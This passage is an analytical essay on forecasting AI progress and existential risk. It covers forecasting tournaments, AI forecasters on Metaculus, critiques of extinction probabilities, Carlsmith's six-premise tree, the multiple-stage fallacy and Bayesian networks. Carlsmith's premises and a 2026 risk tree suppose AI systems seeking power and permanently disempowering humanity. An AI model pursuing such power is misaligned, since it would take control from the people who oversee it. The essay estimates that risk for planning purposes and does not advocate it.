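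Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed eminent analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" could then mean. Over about two decades he collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers: no change, more of something, or less of it. On average the experts barely beat someone who gave each answer the same probability, and they did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

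Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 he and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In randomised comparisons, brief training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. The best 2% of participants, called superforecasters, mostly stayed well above average the following year, so luck can't explain their scores. But most of the questions resolved within a year, and in Tetlock's earlier study, expert accuracy had fallen towards chance for events about five years away.

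In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute applied these methods to much longer horizons in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four months they forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

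The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Hardly anyone changed their estimate after months of paid argument. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broad differences in worldview that weren't specific to AI.

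By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

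Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The institute checked the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes on four measures: three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date of an AI's first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal, which came in July 2025, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%.

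Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million, so neither group was simply pessimistic about technology.

The superforecasters' errors about the speed of AI do not show that they also underestimated the risk of extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between individuals' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk, so we cannot yet use forecasting records to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

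People who follow AI closely have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and worried about catastrophe, who made predictions for the end of 2025:

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
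| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even this group, which expected faster progress than almost anyone else, underestimated revenue by nearly half. It made its largest errors about AI's effects on the world, where forecasters had few earlier figures to extrapolate from. Those who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

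LEAP, a panel that includes AI scientists, executives, economists and superforecasters, has had similar surprises. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, meaning one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI system Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed the announcement on 21 November, about a year after the panel's report. One event can't refute a 60% forecast, but the median expert had allowed a 40% chance that AI would make no such contribution by 2040.

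In the spring of 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert now gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happened, experts expected it around 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Over nine months, experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's importance by 2040, the superforecasters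 by about twice as much.

A month later the panel forecast the risk of catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. The next survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits, and its forecasts under rapid progress included a ten-year increase in life expectancy.

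Forecasters have therefore mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. A strategist could correct for this by moving capability forecasts earlier, much as one would correct Cath's rain forecasts. But it isn't obvious how large the correction should be, and Epoch AI's group predicted too high on software repairs and public concern.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast too, and testing them fairly requires questions that nobody can answer yet. Several early claims that they matched superforecasters were based on questions that had already resolved, whose answers can leak in through the system's training or its searches. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of a series of studies by the forecasting website Metaculus, gave this as a reason to doubt those claims. It cited October 2025 results from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live test, where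 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101.

By July 2026, the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, and it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions.

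*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. The people in the 2024 sample had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. The company also pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about prices matters for strategy because a system that is accurate because it copies a market can't help with questions that have no informative market.

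Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison, because its human professionals and its AI "bots" answer the same new questions in the same season. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

so a negative average means that the humans did better. The ten best bots, combined into a team, scored −20.03 against ten professionals in the second quarter of 2025. On 99 shared questions in the spring of 2026 they scored −1.25, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, put the latest figure at −0.26, far too small a gap to distinguish from chance. On a typical question in 2025 the bots had given what actually happened about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. Four of the ten professionals still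 beat every individual bot. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first victory by an AI in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines.

In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies in these contests, wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He thinks people often use judgment because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and it can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies.

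That helps with the many parts of a strategy that have such frequencies. An AI forecaster could estimate next year's chip prices or a law's chance of passing, and repeat the exercise for a hundred variants with little effort. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest were all about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Nobody has scored these systems on events decades away or on outcomes that can happen only once, so they have no track record on those, and neither do human forecasters.

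### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not use such numbers for this reason, though they do not object to forecasting in general or to private use of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a state may not restrict people's freedom because of a number it can't justify to them, and that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic in only three ways.

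A forecaster can point to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the harm that AI has done so far doesn't help either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from AI would probably imply a tiny risk, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones people fear.

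She can also derive the number from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact would wreck the climate. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate when AI will match the brain from the number of computations a brain performs, but this approach rests on a much shakier assumption and leaves out the question of control.

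The forecaster is left with her own judgment, backed by her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that a record is also a poor test of whether someone overstates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better, a judge would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

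Those huge numbers depend on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose a tournament instead contained 700 independent events, each with a true probability of 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who always said 0.1% would have about a 97% chance of beating one who always said 1%. If the true probability were 1%, the second forecaster would have about the same chance of winning. So a judge with several hundred rare events can detect exaggerated fears of them. But success on these events would be informative about AI extinction only if they resembled it, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

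Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also has an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the upper part of her range. This last point is weaker than it looks, because she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range, which is the right figure for an expected value calculation. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, she should report about 1%, which may seem high to someone who thinks of the median or the most likely value.

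Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defended stated probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), arguing that they make people accountable because others can see who has been right about AI progress. This argument holds for progress but much less for extinction, because short-run accuracy in the XPT had little to do with views on risk.

A better reply is that leaving the number out does not remove it. De Neufville observes that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the rule would halve the chance of catastrophe. It is worth adopting if

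0.5 × risk × 1,000 > 1

or whenever the risk is above 0.2%. Legislators who accept those three figures and reject the rule as too expensive are acting as if the risk is lower than that, whether or not anyone has said so. Writing the number down lets others challenge it. It can also show that a disagreement doesn't matter. If the XPT's two medians had referred to this risk, both 0.38% and 3% would favour the rule. If the rule cost 10 units, the threshold would be 2%, and the two groups would part.

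Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still say that writing down an unjustified number doesn't improve it, and may make it worse if people take it for a measurement. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They advise choosing policies that are sensible across a range of possible risks and helpful even if the risk is negligible, and ranges can replace single probabilities in some decisions. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. As a reader replied under the essay, uncertainty applies in both directions, and their claim about restrictions is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation, with no better reference class than the ones they reject.

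So their argument shows that other people don't have to accept 3% or 0.38% as a finding, but not that someone who has to choose a strategy can do without a probability, since she will act on one anyway. She should expect her figure to be wrong by a large factor and check whether her choice would still make sense if it were.

### Forecasting an event and judging an action

Even a perfectly reliable probability of catastrophe would leave out most of what a strategist needs, including how much different actions would change it. Suppose two people both put it at 5%. One believes nothing anyone does will change it. The other believes it would be 30% without the safety research she expects governments to fund. They agree on the probability, but only the second has reason to think the research is among the most valuable projects in the world.

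Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. If everyone is sure that engineers would deflect an approaching asteroid, the probability of an impact is close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. One can at least estimate how likely an impact would be if nobody responded. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger themselves, and companies work on making their systems controllable simply to have something to sell.

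Choosing between actions requires the probability of catastrophe under each one. LEAP's figures of 2% and 10% come closer to this because they are conditional forecasts, but they don't measure the effect of slowing AI down. Progress might be rapid because rival states are racing, and a law that slowed the companies could leave that rivalry and much of the danger in place.

Almost no judgments about the effects of strategic actions have been scored. When a forecaster says that catastrophe has a 4% chance if a treaty passes and a 7% chance if it doesn't, only one of these futures will happen. Researchers have tried to address this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. When they tested it on questions that included the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were about as good as those from ordinary scoring. But reciprocal scoring can reward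 forecasters who all share a mistake, because they will still predict one another well.

Experiments can check intuitive predictions. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how 15 incentives would change people's effort at a simple typing task, then compared the predictions with the results. The average prediction was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual predictions. DellaVigna and Pope could grade the predictions because they had thousands of workers and could give each incentive to a different group. Strategists could do the same for small parts of their problem, for instance by predicting how much a new training method will reduce a model's misbehaviour and then measuring the reduction.

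## Multiplying probabilities in a tree

The simplest way for a strategist to combine several probability judgments is a probability tree, a diagram of successive possibilities. The alternatives at each fork exclude one another and cover every case, so their probabilities add up to 1. After the first fork, every probability is conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier events on the same path have happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path, and adding the probabilities of all paths that end in the same outcome gives the probability of that outcome.

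### Muehlhauser's illustration

The tree that Muehlhauser sketched in April 2012 began with a single fork, for the event that comes first:

| First event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 0.01 |
| Unfriendly AI | 0.52 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.07 |
| Doom from some other cause | 0.35 |
| Something else | 0.05 |

He chose the figures only for illustration and planned to extend the tree in both directions. Suppose, with more invented figures, that emulation would lead to Friendly AI 30% of the time. That path has a probability of 0.07 × 0.30 = 0.021, so the total probability of Friendly AI rises from 0.01 to 0.031.

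Muehlhauser also wanted to compare actions. His example was a "private push", in which a safety-minded investor outside government spends at least $30 billion on emulation within 30 years, copies Friendly AI researchers into software, and has them solve the problem in time. Suppose the push raised the chance that emulation comes first from 0.07 to 0.12, lowering the chance of unfriendly AI by the same amount, and raised the chance of Friendly AI afterwards from 30% to 50%. The total would then be 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.07, about four percentage points higher than without the push. A reader noticed a mistake in Muehlhauser's own version of this tree. The probabilities of the outcomes with a push must add up to 1, and so must those without one, but he had made all of them together add up to 1.

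A full tree would have had hundreds or thousands of forks. Software would have varied the inputs to find which ones changed the outcome most, and so where effort now would help most. Muehlhauser worried about made-up probabilities, and he also decided that the project was too large for now.

His readers had similar doubts. One complained that the post explained trees but not how to assign the probabilities. Another thought each category contained too many possible designs for anyone to estimate its total probability. This reader added that an unfriendly AI produced by a failed Friendly AI project would be a different kind of system from one built by ordinary developers, and would have its own unknown probability. More branches could separate the two kinds, but someone would still have to supply the extra probabilities.

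### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known tree with carefully considered inputs came nine years later. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise assumes the ones before it:

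| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
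| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*AI Probability Trees*, a summary of the argument, presents these figures as shares of possible worlds. In 35% of them nobody can build the systems by 2070, and in 13% people can but have no strong reason to. In another 31% safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build. In 7% the damage stays below $1 trillion, and in 8% humanity recovers from a huge disaster. The argument therefore fails at the first or third premise in two-thirds of the worlds. Someone now certain that the systems will be possible by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%.

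The product is sensitive to modest changes of opinion. If every premise is ten points higher, with a ceiling of 100%, it becomes

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%

and if every premise is ten points lower,

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6%.

Few people can tell whether they are 40% or 50% confident in a premise, yet errors of this size in the same direction produce answers that differ by a factor of eight. Errors in the least probable premises affect the product most. Changing a 40% premise by ten points changes the product by a quarter, while taking ten points off the last premise changes it by only about a tenth.

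When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Adding eight percentage points to each premise, with the same ceiling, would be enough to produce that increase. Other estimates have changed more. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* appeared about a year after its writer had published an estimate of 3.38%.

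Open Philanthropy also paid for outside reviews, which Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects. Twenty-one superforecasters later answered nearly the same questions for Good Judgment, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports their medians. The table gives some of the answers, in percent:

| | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment hard | Damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
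|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

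Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, gave the highest overall probability, above 77%, which is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Multiplying probabilities did not bring the two men's estimates closer, and no strategy could suit both of them.

The tree shows where people disagree. Lifland's overall probability is about 74 times Garfinkel's. The difficulty of alignment accounts for a factor of 5, the step from damage to a permanent loss of power for 2.7, the arrival date for 2.2, and the other three premises together for 2.6. A productive argument between the two should therefore begin with alignment. The superforecasters thought alignment harder than Carlsmith did but were far more confident that people would contain the damage. They also gave the last premise only 40%. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on that premise because he regards it as largely a question of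 ethics.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying six moderate-looking probabilities can produce a very small number, and Yudkowsky thinks such results are usually wrong. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of winning. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

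Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this kind. People estimate the probabilities of later stages from how the world looks now, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid assigning probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

A small calculation shows how much damage the first error can do. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 30% chance. Her probability for any single stage is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is more likely to be strong, which raises the probability for the second to 75%. By the same reasoning the next four figures are 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. The correct product is

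½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%

or more than five times as much. Yudkowsky suspects that people who know they should update in this way still update too little, because imagining a surprise has less effect than seeing one.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) an egregious case. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes on purpose because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. Another reader still doubted his later figures, because Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that a frozen patient would stay well preserved. If one did, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make revival more likely.

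A careful person can correct the first two errors, which are mistakes in filling in a tree. Carlsmith wrote his premises as conditional probabilities, treated the product as a lower bound, and said he would add a percentage point or two for other routes. He also pointed out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. The habit of choosing moderate probabilities is harder to correct, because it comes from the person filling in the tree. One test for it is to divide the same event differently and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith tried three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he admitted that he had grown used to the six-premise version, so this was a weak test.

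Soares and Lifland wanted to reverse the argument and ask what has to go right. If survival requires six successes, each with a 65% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of survival is 7.5% and that of catastrophe is 92.5%, although none of the inputs looks extreme. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite of the error Yudkowsky described: making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Even very confident inputs can mislead. A commenter under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* noted that ten trivial conditions, such as the universe not having ended, would lower an estimate to about 90% if a forecaster, out of modesty, gave each only 99%.

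The probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe must add up to 100%, so anyone can build a tree of failures and a tree of successes and compare the results. If the tree of failures implies a 5% risk of catastrophe and the tree of successes implies a 92% risk, at least one of them has bad inputs, though the comparison can't show which.

### Does splitting a judgment improve it?

Psychologists have used questions with known answers to test whether splitting an estimate into parts improves it. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported experiments in which 280 people estimated ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse. A year earlier, Max Henrion and colleagues had asked for probability distributions, not just best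 guesses, and found that splitting improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

Splitting an estimate into parts works best when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Somebody who can't guess how much coffee a country drinks may know roughly how many people live there and how much one person drinks. It isn't clear that anyone knows more about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power than about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Splitting may therefore not help with the risk from AI, even though people are very unsure of that risk and it may be extremely small. The arrival date is a better candidate for splitting, because forecasters have at least some trends to work from.

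How a description divides an event also changes how likely people think the event is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that one group estimated a 58% chance that a random American death had a natural cause. Other people, asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, gave estimates of 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%. Naming the causes apparently reminded people of cases that the general phrase did not.

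People tend to underestimate the probability of causes that a diagram omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and the students gave about 8% to "all other problems". The experimenters then removed several major branches. The probability of those branches should have moved into "all other problems" and raised it to about 47%, but students who saw the shorter tree gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. The percentage point or two that Carlsmith added for routes outside his six premises may therefore be too low, since he named only a few of those routes as examples.

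Listing more alternatives therefore tends to raise the judged probability of a disaster, while listing more stages tends to lower it. Some of the answers about AI fit this pattern. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he had named the multiple-stage fallacy as one of his worries. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole. Part of that gap may arise because the median of several people's products need not equal the product of their medians. Nobody knows whether the direct estimates or the products are closer to the truth.

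### Distributions as inputs

Carlsmith multiplied single numbers, although he was unsure of every one. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) replaced them with distributions. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a tree much like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Bates then picked a random respondent's answer for each step, multiplied these answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why humans see no alien civilisations.

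About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates summarized them with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%. This is calculated by converting each of the N probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the Nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks was about 9.7%.

The two averages differ because multiplication makes the results lopsided. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at the other. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25% because 81% is so much larger than the other products.

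Ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 50% by 50% also gives 25%. When the inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so replacing numbers with distributions changes the typical result but not the mean. Bates also multiplied the average answers and got 18.7%, but those averages were geometric means of odds, as was the 1.6%, so the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is not simply the effect of accounting for uncertainty. In the comments under *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates later recalculated the product with ordinary means and got 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the simulations.

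A decision-maker should use the mean risk. Suppose the safety rule from the discussion of extinction probabilities, which halves the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000 units, itself costs 20 units. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 4%, so it is worth adopting at the mean of 9.7% but not at 1.6%. If it halves the risk in every simulated world, its average benefit is 0.5 × 0.097 × 1,000 = 48.5 units, more than twice its cost. Most of that benefit comes from the few worlds where the risk is high, and someone who rejected the rule because most worlds are fairly safe would be ignoring them.

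An employee of the foundation that ran the essay contest Bates entered made the same point with a bet, in a comment on the essay. If you press a button, you either win $80 or lose $20, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so pressing the button gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, so if you relied on it you would refuse a good bet.

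Bates replied that using any single figure throws away useful information, and gave the example of a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder reveals that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% risk, and the others have 1%. The owner should now find out who wired hers, and then either replace the wiring or stop paying for expensive insurance. This is a good reason to keep the distribution when somebody can investigate before acting. An owner who has to decide without investigating should still use the mean.

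The mean risk is also not enough when an action works better in some worlds than in others. Safety research might do a lot to reduce a risk known to be 50%, but may do little if the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, even though the mean is 50% in both cases. The decision-maker needs the reduction in risk in each kind of world, weighted by how likely that world is. Bates's survey can't provide these reductions because it records how people's answers differ, not what anyone could do about the causes.

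The simulation also treats the answers as independent, although someone optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the next. If the two steps in the earlier example are always both 10% or both 90%, their product is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Bates warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and conceded in the comments on the essay that the survey showed some sign of such a correlation.

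The geometric mean of odds is a defensible way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, and it has a good record. Bates got 23.2% by applying it to the respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk. The 1.6% figure is an average of thousands of products, most of which are not any one person's forecast because they combine answers from several people. It would be better to combine complete forecasts first, then take an ordinary mean over the possibilities the decision-maker still has in mind.

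### A map of the debate

In 2026 a team led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for volunteers, published an interactive tree intended for people of every opinion. The team wanted a structure that both optimists and pessimists could accept, so they relied on a rule of probability that holds whatever anyone believes about AI:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(branch) × P(catastrophe | branch)

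The branches exclude one another and cover every case. The first split separates worlds where AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. In the first group, the danger comes mainly from one dominant AI or from several. A single dangerous AI either has an internal model of the catastrophe or lacks one, as an automatic missile-warning system would. If it has a model, it either expects its actions to cause the catastrophe or has made a mistake. Users enter their own probabilities and can change the time limit or replace extinction with a smaller danger.

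This avoids one of the errors that Yudkowsky described, because no route to catastrophe can fall outside the tree. Building the tree also helped the team notice that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the disaster. When they split the cases, they came to think that mistakes by otherwise well-behaved systems were much more likely than they had previously thought.

The website includes a sensitivity analysis, which shows how fast the total changes as each input changes. For a split into two branches with probabilities q and 1 − q, where catastrophe has probability a in the first and b in the second,

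total = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Raising a by one point raises the total by q points, so revising the estimate for a branch changes the total more when that branch is likely. Raising q by one point changes the total by a − b points, so it has no effect if the two branches are equally dangerous.

Another function compares two people's estimates. In the team's example, one user gives catastrophe a 10% chance if the danger comes from several AIs, and the other gives it 15%. If the first user accepts the second's figure, her total moves 2.2 percentage points towards his. Agreeing on one branch can also move the totals further apart. This happens when someone who is more worried overall but less worried about that branch adopts the other person's figure, which raises her total further. Users can also enter ranges and see which input they would have to make more precise to narrow the total most.

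Several readers thought the tree left out the questions their own estimates depended on: how fast AI would take off, whether present alignment methods would work on stronger systems, and whether governments would agree to a ban. Two of them saw no point in asking whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe. A member of the team replied that this question separates planning systems from simple software, which many definitions of AI include, and that any shared tree will have parts that mean a great deal to some users and nothing to others.

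The readers' complaint is stronger than that reply suggests. Complete coverage is easy, because any yes-or-no question, even an irrelevant one, covers every case. A useful split separates dangerous worlds from safe ones, or worlds where an action helps from worlds where it doesn't. The sensitivity figures measure how much the total would change if the user revised her estimates, but none of the splits represents an action she could take. Muehlhauser's tree with a private push was much cruder, but it compared two courses of action.

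Adding the missing questions would soon make the tree unmanageable. A treaty would affect the danger from one AI and from several, so it would have to appear on both branches of that split, with separate probabilities on each. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths. Muehlhauser foresaw this in 2012 and thought a larger model would need influence diagrams, which are closely related to Bayesian networks and draw each variable only once.

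## Representing how considerations depend on one another

In a Bayesian network each variable appears once, with arrows to it from the variables it directly depends on, known as its parents. The arrows never form a loop. Every variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete scenario is the product of one entry from each table:

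P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s. Researchers can use them to estimate how much a law that slows AI companies would help if a race between states continued.

### A network with three variables

Suppose there is a 50% chance that states race to build advanced AI, and the chance of fast progress is 80% if they race and 20% if they don't. These figures are all invented. Catastrophe depends on both whether states race and how fast progress is, so the diagram has an arrow from each of these to catastrophe.

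| Race | Fast progress | Probability of this combination | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 20% |
| Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 15% |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 5% |
| No | No | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 2% |

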